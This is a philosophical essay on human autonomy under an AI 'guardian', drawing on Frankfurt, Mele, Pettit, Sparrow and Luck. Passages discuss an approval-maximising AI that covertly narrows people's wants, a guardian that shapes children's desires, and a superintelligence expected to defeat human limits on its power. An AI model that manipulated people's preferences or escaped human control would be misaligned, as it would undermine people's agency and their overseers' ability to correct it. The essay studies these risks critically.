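Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, explain why a person can feel in control of a choice that somebody else has steered. On a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain predicts what an action will bring about and compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, the person feels that she did it. This check works well for detecting that somebody else moved her arm, but it doesn't reveal that somebody else influenced her goals. A resident who has been steered intends to tick "farming",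 ticks it and sees the tick appear. The result matches her prediction, so she feels in control.

People can also feel controlled when nobody has interfered with their judgment, as a driver who hates the seat belt law may. A survey would be more useful if it explained to people exactly how a system had influenced them and then asked whether they still stood by their choice. Some would, and their answer would be better evidence of autonomy than a feeling of control they had before they knew about the influence.

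### When a helpful system shapes what people ask for

The guardian discussed so far has its own preferences about where people should go. Mitelut and colleagues argue that people could lose control even to what AI researchers call an intent-aligned system, one that only tries to give people what they want. They support this prediction with a toy model and haven't observed such a loss of control in anyone.

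An intent-aligned system chooses the action it expects people to approve of most, given their intentions. In simplified notation, it picks the action a that maximises

E[H(a), I]

where I is what the person intends, H(a) is how she would rate the action, and E is the system's expectation. This treats I as fixed. But advice also affects what people want next, so each recommendation can change the I that the system will serve tomorrow. Since simple, predictable wants are easier to satisfy, Mitelut and colleagues expect a system that maximises approval to drift towards making people's wants simple and predictable. It needn't lie or seek power to do so.

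In the researchers' simulation, a person chooses among four options 10,000 times. All four are equally rewarding in the long run. When only random influences changed how much she valued each option, she kept using all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it expected her to value most and slightly raised its value to her. Each push was only 1/200 as strong as the random influences, yet she ended up choosing a single option almost every time.

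Such a weak push can matter because random influences mostly cancel out. As a rough calculation, if a random influence moves a value up or down by 1 in each round, then after 10,000 rounds the value will typically have moved by about 100, the square root of 10,000. If the AI also pushes the value by 1/200 each round, always in the same direction, its pushes add up to 50. The AI's influence is too small to notice in any one round, but it ends up half as large as the net effect of the random influences, and it favours whichever option is already ahead.

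The model assumes what most needs proof, that recommending an option makes a person value it more and keeps doing so indefinitely. The simulated person never gets bored, asks a neighbour or wonders about the adviser. So the simulation shows that a helpful system could narrow people's choices under these assumptions, but it doesn't support Mitelut and colleagues' claim that real systems will.

It is also natural to object that people value having choices, so a system that had really learned their values would protect them. Mitelut and colleagues reply that the wish to keep one's options is as open to influence as any other wish, so the system needs a separate goal of preserving them. They propose adding a score for the person's future goals:

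K = Σ Uᵢ f(gᵢ)

Here f(gᵢ) is how much goal i would contribute to her well-being after the system acts, including whether she could achieve it. The weight Uᵢ is 1 if that value has held steady or risen, and a penalty applies if it has fallen. The penalty can be so large that no gain in other goals makes up for the loss. This score suits variant C better than counting options does. If years of advice had made fishing hopeless for a resident, the score would reflect the loss even though fishing was still allowed.

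But somebody has to estimate f for every goal, and Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems must increasingly do this because people won't be able to follow the consequences. As with Nesov's test, the residents would be relying on the system they wanted to check. Another of their remedies, a fixed limit on how far the AI can shift the value of any option, is cruder but easier to check. In the simulation, it kept all four options in use. Nobody can directly observe how much a resident values fishing, so a real limit would have to apply to the guardian's conduct. The guardian might be allowed to recommend farming once, when asked, but never to tick the box.

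## Are people's wants their own if the system formed them?

A guardian that steers people has to work around wants they already have. Under variant D (formation), the guardian instead raises children so that they never want the two ways of life it has removed.

Marta, who is thirty, grew up this way. The lives the guardian removed included that of a high-altitude mountaineer. At school she heard stories in which climbers froze to death or left orphans behind, and her teachers praised children who turned down dares. She now runs a farm she loves. She reasons well, has never wanted to climb, and would refuse a pill that gave her the urge. Philosophers disagree about whether she governs her own life, largely because they disagree about whether it matters where a want came from.

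### Wanting to have the wants you have

On procedural accounts, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how she formed it or whether she endorses it, not on what she desires. The best known account comes from Harry Frankfurt, who also devised the case of Black and Jones. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt points out that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act.

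Frankfurt compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict doesn't want to act on his craving, so when he does, he can fairly say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug even if he wished he didn't want it. But he takes it of his own free will, because he wants this desire to move him.

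Marta's will is freer than the willing addict's. Her desire to farm isn't irresistible, and if she came to prefer teaching, which she sometimes thinks about, she could teach instead. Frankfurt's test for a free will concerns the first-order desires a person actually has, and Marta has no desire to climb. She is also free to do everything she wants to do. Frankfurt says that someone with both freedom of will and freedom of action has "all the freedom it is possible to desire".

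Frankfurt's account was about free will, but other philosophers adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. On that model, Marta is autonomous, whatever part the guardian played in her upbringing. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whose addiction was deliberately caused by someone else. In Frankfurt's view, the addict and the person who caused the addiction may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may both be fully responsible for turning on a light.

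Gary Watson raised the standard objection to Frankfurt's view in *Free Agency* (1975). Watson argues that a second-order volition is just another desire, so bringing one into a conflict only adds another competing desire. A person might care as little about her second-order desires as the wanton cares about his cravings. If she needs a third-order desire to make a second-order one hers, she needs a fourth-order desire to make the third hers, and so on without end. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and answered that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson thinks this answer is arbitrary because Frankfurt only asserts that the series stops.

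According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt later explained that a commitment is decisive when a person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating. That is a fair account of how people make up their minds, but it doesn't help us decide whether Marta's wants are her own, because she has no reservations about her life only because the guardian raised her to have none.

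Watson himself holds that a person acts freely when she acts on her values, the aims she would defend, when calm, as part of a good life. Upbringing can leave her with aversions that she doesn't value. Someone raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still shrink from it when she no longer sees any reason to stay married. If Marta only shudders at the sight of a rope, Watson could say that her aversion isn't one of her values. But the guardian could have formed her judgement as well as her reflexes. Watson adds that nobody can question all her values at once, because she has to rely on some to question others. If the guardian gave Marta all of her values, she has no independent standard for judging what it did.

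In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin (1981) holds that an autonomous person identifies with the influences that motivate her, and that this identification must meet certain procedural constraints, a requirement he calls procedural independence. Hypnosis and deception violate it, but the requirement can't exclude every desire with an outside cause, because then nobody would be autonomous. Samantha Vice's thesis *Personal Autonomy* (1999) quotes Dworkin as saying that the difficulty is to separate the influences that subvert people's ability to reflect from those that improve it.

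Dworkin's verdict on Marta therefore depends on how the guardian taught her. She lacks procedural independence if her teachers encouraged her to question everything except the ban on climbing, but she may have it if they also taught her to argue with the stories. It doesn't matter that she ended up wanting what the guardian preferred, since Dworkin says an autonomous person can be "a tyrant or a slave".

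Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires, and held that they need only be able to ask whether they do. Marta is able to ask this, but it has never occurred to her. Vice objects that a capacity people never use gives them no real control over their lives, and tests Dworkin's account on Mr Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Stevens thinks at length about what makes a great butler, but hardly considers whether to spend his life as one.

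### Would she mind if she knew?

John Christman judges whether a desire is a person's own by how she came to have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes two versions of his test. In the original, the desire is hers if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. In the later version, the desire is hers if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it arose, where feeling alienated means judging it negatively or reacting against it.

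Suppose Marta finds the guardian's old teaching plan in an archive. It lists which stories to tell at which age and states the aim that no child should leave school wanting to climb. Her indifference to mountains is her own if she laughs and says the guardian did her a favour, but not if she is appalled and starts to see it as the guardian's work. She will probably laugh, since she is happy and has never missed mountains.

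Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, doubts that such a test can detect thorough manipulation, because Marta's reaction would come from her present mind, which the guardian formed. A manipulator can leave a person able to reflect but make the implanted values so central to her identity that she judges other things by them and rarely judges the values themselves. A guardian could raise children to admire its teaching methods, and they would pass Christman's test because of the upbringing the test was supposed to examine.

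Paul Benson had already raised a similar objection with a more ordinary example. An eighteen-year-old student has good marks, many friends and an active life, but she feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money on it. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance so deeply that she probably wouldn't have resisted it even if she had noticed she was learning it. Defenders of historical accounts can add that the reflection itself must be free of distortion. But then they have to say which influences distort reflection, a difficulty Dworkin also faced.

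The original version of the test can also be too strict. A pianist whose father bullied him into practising might have resisted if he had understood what was happening, but love playing now. It would be strange to say that his love of music isn't his own.

### Same mind, different history

Alfred Mele's case of Ann and Beth, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is the best-known argument that how people came to have their values matters to their autonomy. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to produce more and hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, then brainwashers to give Beth the same values without her knowledge. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and approves of her new life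 when she reflects on it.

Ann and Beth now have the same psychology in the respects that matter. Any account that considers only their present minds must imply the same verdict for both, but it seems obvious that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's is the dean's. Frankfurt accepts that their histories make no difference. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025) quotes his view that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, it doesn't matter to his responsibility "how he got that way".

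Mele's case is convincing about Beth, but the brainwashers overwrote values that Beth had worked out for herself, whereas Marta had no earlier values to overwrite. In the 2025 article, Mele restates conditions under which manipulation removes responsibility: the victim had a long-standing system of values, was responsible for having it, and lost it when manipulators suddenly transformed her without her consent. Someone the guardian has raised since birth doesn't meet these conditions. That doesn't prove she is autonomous, because there may be other ways to lose responsibility or autonomy.

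Mele also doesn't require a person to have helped form her own values. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values, and who can drop any of them instantly. He thinks that if such a being is possible, her values could be her own from the first moment. So Marta's lack of any say in her first values doesn't settle whether they are her own.

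Mele's 1995 account of compelled values is more useful here. As Weimer explains it, a value is roughly compelled if a person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and left her practically unable to shed it. Those capacities may be modest. A seven-year-old can ask what is so bad about climbing and tell when the answer is silly. Teachers who answer her honestly engage her judgement, whereas a guardian bypasses it by choosing stories and praise so that the question never occurs to her. On this account, Marta's indifference isn't her own if the guardian bypassed her judgement when she was a child and nothing she could do now would change how she feels.

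Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's account in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* to argue that a robot might have every capacity usually required for moral agency and still lack autonomy, because engineers made it what it is. Like Marta, a robot has no earlier self that someone could overwrite. If this argument works, people can lack autonomy because of how someone made them, even if they were never any different. But Marta could ask questions as a child, so the argument applies to her only to the extent that her guardian's teaching resembled engineering.

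### Content, but not in charge

Relational accounts make autonomy depend partly on a person's standing and power in relation to others. Marina Oshana's account, among the most demanding, requires an autonomous person to have actual power and authority over the matters important to directing her life, within a framework of rules she has set for herself. A medieval serf lacked this power however he felt about his situation, because his lord controlled the routine matters of his life.

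Oshana applies the account to the Deferential Wife, a character the philosopher Thomas Hill invented. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. On Frankfurt's account she seems autonomous, because she defers wholeheartedly. Oshana says the wife isn't autonomous, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she *is* subservient". Another of Oshana's examples, Taliban Woman, can't support herself financially, travel without a male relative's permission or decide how her daughters are educated. Even if she endorses all this, she has no practical control over her life.

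Marta is in a better position than either of them. She decides what to grow, whom to marry and whether to sell up and teach. But like Taliban Woman, she has no say in how her children learn what to want, because the guardian forms their wants too. Oshana would count that against Marta's autonomy even if Marta were pleased with the results. She would say the same about a neighbour who had somehow grown up longing for the mountains. On her account, then, forming people's desires is objectionable mainly because of who controls the process, not because formed desires are a problem in themselves.

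Critics reply that this disqualifies people who knowingly choose obedience. A woman may understand her religion's demands, consider the alternatives and decide to submit to her husband. Andrea Westlund thinks such a woman may still be self-governing if she is prepared to answer for her commitments when other people challenge them. She doesn't have to be persuaded by the challenge, but she has to treat it as addressed to her. Critics also find it disrespectful to tell a competent adult that her considered way of life isn't her own, and they worry that "autonomous" will come to mean "living as liberals would like".

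Oshana can answer that a person may autonomously choose obedience and then live without autonomy, just as someone who freely sold himself into slavery would still be a slave. Her view also doesn't make autonomy depend on what people want. A newly released prisoner who would rather be back in prison is autonomous, provided he is competent, because he now has control over his life. Other philosophers add that saying someone lacks autonomy needn't express disrespect, since there are other things worth living for.

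This is a good answer for people who have given up the power to leave. It applies less clearly to a nun who obeys her abbess but could leave tomorrow, since she keeps a good deal of control. The objection also offers the guardian little help with Marta, because it defends people who considered the alternatives and chose to obey, and Marta never considered climbing.

In *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000), Natalie Stoljar discusses women who took risks with contraception, drawing on interviews by the sociologist Kristin Luker. Many of the women had weighed the costs and benefits, so procedural accounts tend to count their decisions as autonomous. Stoljar argues that the decisions weren't autonomous, because the women had absorbed oppressive norms about women's sexuality and worth that shaped their reasoning. On her view, autonomy depends partly on the content of the beliefs and preferences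 that people act on.

If Stoljar is right, we need to know exactly what Marta learned. "Climbing at that height often kills people" is true and doesn't demean anyone. "People like you can't be trusted to judge danger" teaches her that she has a lower standing than the guardian, which would give her a reason to defer to it about much more than mountains. Stoljar's argument is strong against the second lesson but weak against the first, and the guardian could teach only the first.

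Susan Wolf's case of JoJo also concerns childhood. JoJo's father, a sadistic dictator, raises him to share his values, and JoJo embraces them completely. Wolf argues that JoJo isn't free or responsible because his upbringing has destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. Marta may well keep that ability. She could judge cruelty, fairness and crop prices very well while being unable to see why anyone would risk their life for a view.

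### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, a desire that has changed to fit the available options. The fox hasn't learned anything new about the grapes. He stops wanting them because it is unpleasant to want what he can't have, and he doesn't notice the change. Elster contrasts this with the Stoic practice of training yourself to want less, in which you know what you are doing and why.

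The fox once wanted the grapes, but other writers use "adaptive preference" more broadly, to include preferences that come from lifelong habit. Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a poor woman in India who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but also simply part of a woman's lot. Marta's indifference is closer to this kind because she can't remember a time before it, although nobody is hurting her.

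Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are autonomous, and many think they clearly are not. Marilyn Friedman thinks that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband might do so autonomously if, on reflection, she cares most about her religious or moral view of marriage. Friedman adds that coercive conditions make people's choices less likely to reflect their deeper concerns, and that such a woman is less autonomous than one who rejects the norms that keep women in abusive marriages.

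Isaiah Berlin argued that people aren't free just because they can do what they want. If freedom were only the absence of frustrated desires, a ruler could make people free by removing the desires he didn't intend to satisfy. Berlin wrote that someone who can't heal a wounded leg can stop the pain by cutting it off, but that doesn't make him healthier than someone who keeps both legs. A person who retreats to what Berlin called an "inner citadel", where he wants only what nobody can take from him, may be calm or even admirable, but he hasn't become politically freer. Christman notes in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* that Berlin attacked this picture of the self but admitted that self-government has a place among the values of a free society.

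Berlin's argument refutes the claim that Marta has as much freedom as anyone could desire. The mountains are closed to her whether or not she cares, just as they are under variant A, so forming her wants doesn't restore the freedom the guardian took away. But the argument concerns only what she can do. It would take a separate argument to show whether forming her wants also damages her autonomy.

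In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but thinks Elster didn't properly explain why. He argues that they depend on covert influence, meaning that a person has the preference for a reason she must remain unaware of. If the fox in the fable understood that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on believing it. If a preference depends on a person's ignorance of why she has it, she hasn't decided on it for herself. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less can know what she is doing, so her preferences can still be autonomous.

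This is why the teaching plan in the archive matters in Marta's case. If her indifference would vanish once she understood where it came from, the guardian's influence was covert, and her indifference wasn't fully her own. But people keep some desires even after learning how they were formed. If she learned that every story about frozen climbers was true and that the guardian had simply told her a lot of them, she might reasonably still agree with them.

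### Nobody chooses an upbringing

The guardian's best defence is that every child gets her first desires from people she didn't choose, by methods she couldn't consent to. Marta's great-grandparents grew up without a guardian, but their parents still taught them which foods were disgusting, which god to worship and which careers were beneath them. If such influence destroys autonomy, nobody has ever been autonomous. If it doesn't, critics of the guardian must explain why its influence is worse than a village's.

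Philosophers who write about autonomy accept most of this. Joel Feinberg observed that the self that helps make a newer self is always a product of outside influences and an earlier, less fully formed self. Some want the state to shape children for the sake of their autonomy, and Schinkel (2010) discusses writers who would require every school, including private and religious ones, to promote it. Culp, in *What Can we Learn from 'Postmodern' Critiques of Education*, raises the possibility that even this kind of education involves authoritarian indoctrination, despite claims to the contrary. Education shapes children's desires too, so this can't be what separates it from the guardian's formation.

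Openness about the method may be what separates teaching from brainwashing. Teachers can usually tell parents, and later the pupils themselves, what they are doing and why, whereas a brainwasher generally can't. This fits Colburn's explanation, and it would rule out a guardian that kept its teaching plan secret. But parents also influence children in ways they don't announce. They don't tell a two-year-old that they are praising her for sharing so that she will become generous, and she wouldn't understand if they did. At most they can be open with her when she is older. The guardian could likewise give every resident the full plan at eighteen, but by then it would already have shaped their wants. Openness therefore helps only if people can still act on what they learn.

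Vice argues that desires forced on a person need not stay alien to her, because people do re-examine such desires and rebuild their lives. Whether she can still view them critically and change matters more than the fact that they were forced on her. She also has to keep that ability. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who makes herself a heroin addict for research, later judges the experiment too dangerous, and can't get rid of the craving. Although she acquired the craving autonomously, she no longer possesses it autonomously. Weimer concludes that people need continuing control over their desires as well as a good history of how they acquired them.

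To revise their wants, people need material to think with as well as the skill to do it. Diana Meyers describes education programmes in communities that practise female genital cutting. One encouraged women to explore their feelings about their own sexuality, and another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. These programmes also tried to change what people wanted, but by giving women more to think with. Feinberg held, in a passage that Schinkel quotes, that the state can't properly select the best influences for a child and can only insist that "all public influences be kept open". Marta's school closed off one of these influences, since she never heard from a climber who was glad to have climbed.

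A community could check for this from the outside, because an education that leaves people able to revise their desires will normally produce some dissenters. Suppose each resident had a 1 per cent chance of coming to want a climber's life, independently of the others. In a community of 1,000, about ten people would want it, and the chance that nobody would is about 1 in 23,000. If nobody in the community has ever wanted to climb, either climbing has no appeal, which the history of mountaineering makes hard to believe, or the guardian has prevented the desire from arising. But dissenters alone don't prove that the rest are free to revise their desires, since the guardian may have tried to shape everyone's desires and failed with a few people.

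The remaining test is whose purposes the influence serves. Beth's dean wanted more publications, and it seems worse to form someone's desires for your own benefit than for theirs. But this test works poorly on its own. Parents have purposes of their own, such as having grandchildren or finding someone to take over the shop, yet many of their children grow up autonomous. A perfectly unselfish guardian could still leave Marta unable to change her mind. A good purpose matters more if it includes her eventual independence.

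In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson contrasts taking part in a relationship with someone, which exposes you to resentment, gratitude and argument, with taking an "objective attitude" and seeing her as something to manage, cure or train. If your attitude towards someone is wholly objective, you can only pretend to reason with her. Parents of small children have to combine the two attitudes, but they shift steadily towards treating the child as someone to reason with as she grows. A guardian that was educating Marta would make the same shift, and would eventually have to treat her desire to climb, if she developed one, as a view to argue with.

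Of the three candidates, the capacity for revision best distinguishes education from formation, because it concerns what Marta can still do about her desires. Openness gives her the information she needs to revise them, and the guardian's purposes help us predict whether it will leave her able to do so. A guardian that met these standards could still warn children about mountains, vividly and often, but it would have to let Marta's daughter read a climber's memoir and draw her own conclusions. The guardian in variant D can't allow that unless it already knows she won't want to climb.

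## Can people be free under a power that never interferes?

Unlike the guardian that worked hard on raising Marta, another guardian might do nothing at all. It could close any of the eight ways of life tomorrow and nobody could stop it, but it has never closed one and has no plans to. The residents farm, fish and climb as they please. By Isaiah Berlin's negative idea of liberty, they have lost no liberty, since nobody obstructs them. Philip Pettit thinks they are unfree anyway, because they do this only as long as the guardian lets them.

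The dispute matters for variants A (limits only) and E (residents' control), which have the same limits and differ only in whether the residents can change them. Republicans think this difference determines whether the residents are free. Their critics think it matters only if it changes what is likely to happen to the residents.

### What makes a power dominating

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gave three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that:

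1. it is able to interfere with the other
2. nothing stops it from doing so arbitrarily
3. the interference would affect some of the choices open to the other.

For Pettit, domination doesn't require actual interference. A slave with a kind master may never receive an order, but the master could give one at any moment. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) adds that such a slave will probably adjust his behavior to please the master, who then controls him without doing anything. Pettit also describes a horse that goes where it likes because its rider has let the reins go slack, though the rider could still use them to steer it.

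People can also face interference without domination. Pettit remarks that an alcoholic may thank you for locking up his drinks cupboard. In a later version of the example, the drinker hands you the key himself and tells you to return it only on a day's notice. If you refuse him a drink tonight, you interfere with him, but on his instructions, and he can end the arrangement tomorrow. Variant E works the same way for a whole community.

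In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary, whether or not it was capricious, when nothing forced the powerful party to track the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. In his later books he writes of uncontrolled interference, which the person affected doesn't control. The two definitions nearly always cover the same cases for human rulers, but they can differ for a machine. Suppose engineers built a guardian that could not help serving the residents' interests as the residents see them. Its power wouldn't be arbitrary in the 1997 sense, because its design forces it to serve them, but it would still be uncontrolled, because the engineers chose that design and the residents can't adjust it.

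Variant A has fixed, published rules, but whether they prevent arbitrary power depends on whether the guardian can rewrite them. If it can, the rules barely bind it. If it can't, the residents are safe from its changes of mind, but they can't amend the rules either. A republican might consider this second arrangement safer, but probably wouldn't consider it self-rule.

Pettit also offers a rule of thumb, the eyeball test: free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, however unequal their wealth. Someone who fails the test probably has a master, but passing it proves little, because people don't always sense their own position accurately. A resident who grew up admiring the guardian might feel at ease chatting with it, but its power over her would be no smaller.

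### Why a friendly superintelligence would still be a master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Much later work on AI safety has tried to improve our luck by making sure that a superintelligence would care about us. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that success would not solve the problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

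1. We should want to be free.
2. We are free only if nothing dominates us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us, whatever it wants.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So it would dominate us, and we should not want it to exist.

Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that people might build such a machine. Most replies attack the fourth step.

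Sparrow rejects the simplest reply, that a friendly machine would interfere only for our good, arguing that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Pettit similarly argues that a paternalist who acts on his own view of your interests instead of yours is imposing his will on you. A superintelligence would probably judge the residents' interests better than they do, but they would still have no say in its judgment.

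Sparrow holds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must offer reasons that its citizens can accept, and the citizens must be able to check it when they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. He grants that there is something in the idea of a machine that acts as a civil service rather than a legislature, listening to our deliberations and carrying out what we decide. But people who write about superintelligence generally expect it to defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If they are right, it would consult us only because it chose to, and we would have no remedy if it stopped.

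Suppose we had a guarantee that the machine would never want to act against us or to change that about itself. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he argues that the machine would still dominate us because it could harm us if it wanted to. To keep our freedom, we would need a machine that *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, and he wonders whether something that can't form certain desires would count as an agent. Locking in its motives would also be dangerous, because its fixed idea of our interests might differ from ours.

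The difference between a power that never will want to interfere and one that cannot want to is small but important. Republican theorists ask what would happen if the powerful changed their minds, which is a sensible question about a human master because people do. If a machine's design rules out the change, it is less clear what we are supposed to imagine. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, also points out that a decent person can't form a real desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes her less of an agent.

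Even a perfect guarantee fails by Pettit's later definition, though, which takes "arbitrary" power to mean "uncontrolled" power. The residents would owe their safety to the engineers, not to anything they could do themselves. If they thought the machine was slightly wrong about their interests, they could not correct it. Sparrow seems to allow that a machine incapable of ill will would leave us free, but someone who accepts Pettit's later definition should disagree.

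A different kind of reply denies that a machine can be anyone's master. In "Rule by Automation," an essay Hamilton discusses, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will to impose. It also removes officials' discretion in applying rules, and with it the influence of their moods, hunger and pride. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, its customers need to be able to challenge the decision, or the algorithm will simply pass on the will of the people who made it.

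This is a fair account of a formula that scores loan applications, but it fits the guardian less well. A system that judges which ways of life are too dangerous exercises the discretion that Sparks and Jayaram hoped to remove. Anyone who insists that the system has no will of its own has to say whose will its rules express.

Sparrow accepts that in some circumstances we should agree to become a machine's pets, so he doesn't claim that freedom outweighs everything. But he says that even then we should see the prospect as a threat, not a promise.

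### Would we want God to exist?

Luck compares the decision to build a superintelligence with the decision to board a plane. People fly despite the risk of death because the best outcome, a safe arrival, is also the most likely. If the best outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few terrible days, people could decide to stay home without knowing the odds. Likewise, if life under a friendly superintelligence is the best we can hope for, and that life is bad, we already have enough reason not to build one.

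To find out whether it is bad, Luck replaces "a friendly superintelligence" with "God" in Sparrow's argument. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers from these traits that God is perfectly good. Sparrow's points all seem to apply to God too. God's goodness would not give us control over what God did. God might consider our preferences before flooding the world, but we could not remove God from power if we disliked the decision. We would certainly fail the eyeball test. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that there is no God.

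Luck expects many people to find that conclusion hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God. Others accept it readily. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, has written that he doesn't want there to be a God, and a consistent republican could say the same. The parallel is also a weaker defense of machines than it looks, because Swinburne's God is good by nature, while a guardian is good only if its makers designed it correctly, which the residents have to take on trust.

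Luck doesn't dispute that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but he rejects the first premise, using two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives humanity marvellous technology, and people become decadent despite its efforts. Afraid of losing their luxuries, they decide to attack any alien civilization that might come to rival them. In one future, the machine can't act against human interests, so humanity goes on to destroy or dominate every other sentient being. In the other, the machine stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though it is the only one in which the machine dominates us.

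On the republican view, police who stop a massacre don't dominate anyone, because they act under laws that citizens control. A republican can't say the same here, because a humanity bent on war would vote to repeal any rule that stood in its way, and under variant E it could. Luck has therefore identified a real drawback of residents' control, since a community that can abolish its limits can abolish the good ones. But his example concerns harm to others. The guardian removed two ways of life, such as mountain climbing, because they endangered the people who lived them, and the case for preventing an atrocity doesn't extend to that.

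Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally" rather than maximally free. An optimal dominator would leave us as much freedom as it could while keeping the power to interfere when interfering is right. Luck thinks it should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette but not from scolding a child a little too harshly, because preventing that smaller wrong isn't worth the parent's loss of freedom.

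Anca Gheaus argued in 2021 that nobody can raise children without dominating them. To end the domination, we would have to make it impossible for parents to misuse their power and get away with it. That would deprive children of more important things, including adequate care and intimacy with their parents. Constant inspections of homes, for example, might prevent some cruelty but would also end the family life children need. Gheaus thinks we should choose the least dominating way of raising children that still gives them what they need.

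Luck says he isn't treating adults as children. He uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. But Gheaus's reasoning favors variant E when applied to the guardian. Parents need unsupervised power because closeness requires privacy. A guardian that publishes rules about mountains has no such closeness with the residents, so they would lose no closeness by making it answer to them. If the least dominating arrangement that works is the right one, variant A is acceptable only where E would fail.

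Sparrow and Luck agree on more than one would expect from their titles. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would leave us less free, and denies only that this must make its existence bad. Sparrow concedes that the loss of freedom might sometimes be worth accepting. They differ about how much this loss matters and how far we should count on getting the right kind of master. Luck isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind.

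### Does it matter how likely interference is?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object to an earlier step in Pettit's argument. In essays published in 2008, they argued that power reduces a person's freedom only to the extent that it makes interference probable. On their view, a person can lose freedom even if nobody has stopped her yet. Carter measures freedom by the *combinations* of actions open to someone, each weighted by the probability that others would let her carry it out.

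Suppose two guardians have identical powers, and neither bothers a farmer who keeps quiet. If she criticises the first, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it will take her farm that year. With the second, the chance is 60 per cent.

| What she might do this year | Chance she can, unlikely interferer | Chance she can, likely interferer |
|---|---|---|
| Farm and keep quiet | 100% | 100% |
| Farm and criticise the guardian | 99.9% | 40% |

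On Carter and Kramer's view, a power that would be likely to take a farmer's land if she criticized it removes much of her freedom, even if she never criticizes it and so keeps her farm. A power that could take the farm but is unlikely to do so removes almost none. Both powers meet Pettit's three conditions for domination, because either could take the farm at will.

Pettit replies that if freedom depended on the chance of interference, people could make themselves free by grovelling, which can't be right. Suppose the farmer lives under the likely interferer and learns to flatter it, so that the chance of it taking her farm drops to nothing. Pettit compares this with Berlin's argument that people don't become free by giving up the wants they can't satisfy. Berlin thought that freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds that there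 must be "no doorkeeper who can close a door". He argues that if the farmer can't make herself free by adapting her wants, she can't do it by flattering the interferer either.

The reply works against someone who looks only at what is likely to happen to her given how she behaves now. It works less well against Carter and Kramer, who can point to the bottom row of the table. Flattering the guardian changes what she does without changing which combinations of actions are open to her, so she still has only a 40 per cent chance of both criticising it and farming.

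The two sides still disagree about whether someone who could interfere, but is unlikely to, makes others less free. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbors but doesn't want power and goes off to live alone. Kramer sees no reason to think the neighbors have lost any freedom. Pettit's view implies that they have, even though nothing in their lives has changed.

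A guardian differs from the giant in ways that support Pettit's argument. The giant's neighbors can watch him for years and see that he likes being alone, whereas residents would have to judge how likely the guardian was to interfere mainly from what it chose to show them. Small probabilities also add up. A farmer who criticised the unlikely interferer every year for 50 years would have about a 5 per cent chance of losing her farm, and in a community with a million critics the interferer would take about a thousand farms a year. Above all, the 0.1 per cent figure describes the guardian's present inclinations. If those changed overnight, the probability might be 60 per cent by morning, and the farmer could do nothing about it.

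People also adapt long before anyone interferes. Hamilton describes a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browsing window so that ads on other devices won't spoil the surprise. No one has ordered him to do this, but he is already changing his behavior because of an algorithm. Sparrow expects people under a superintelligence to adapt much more, working to please it as cats and dogs work to please us.

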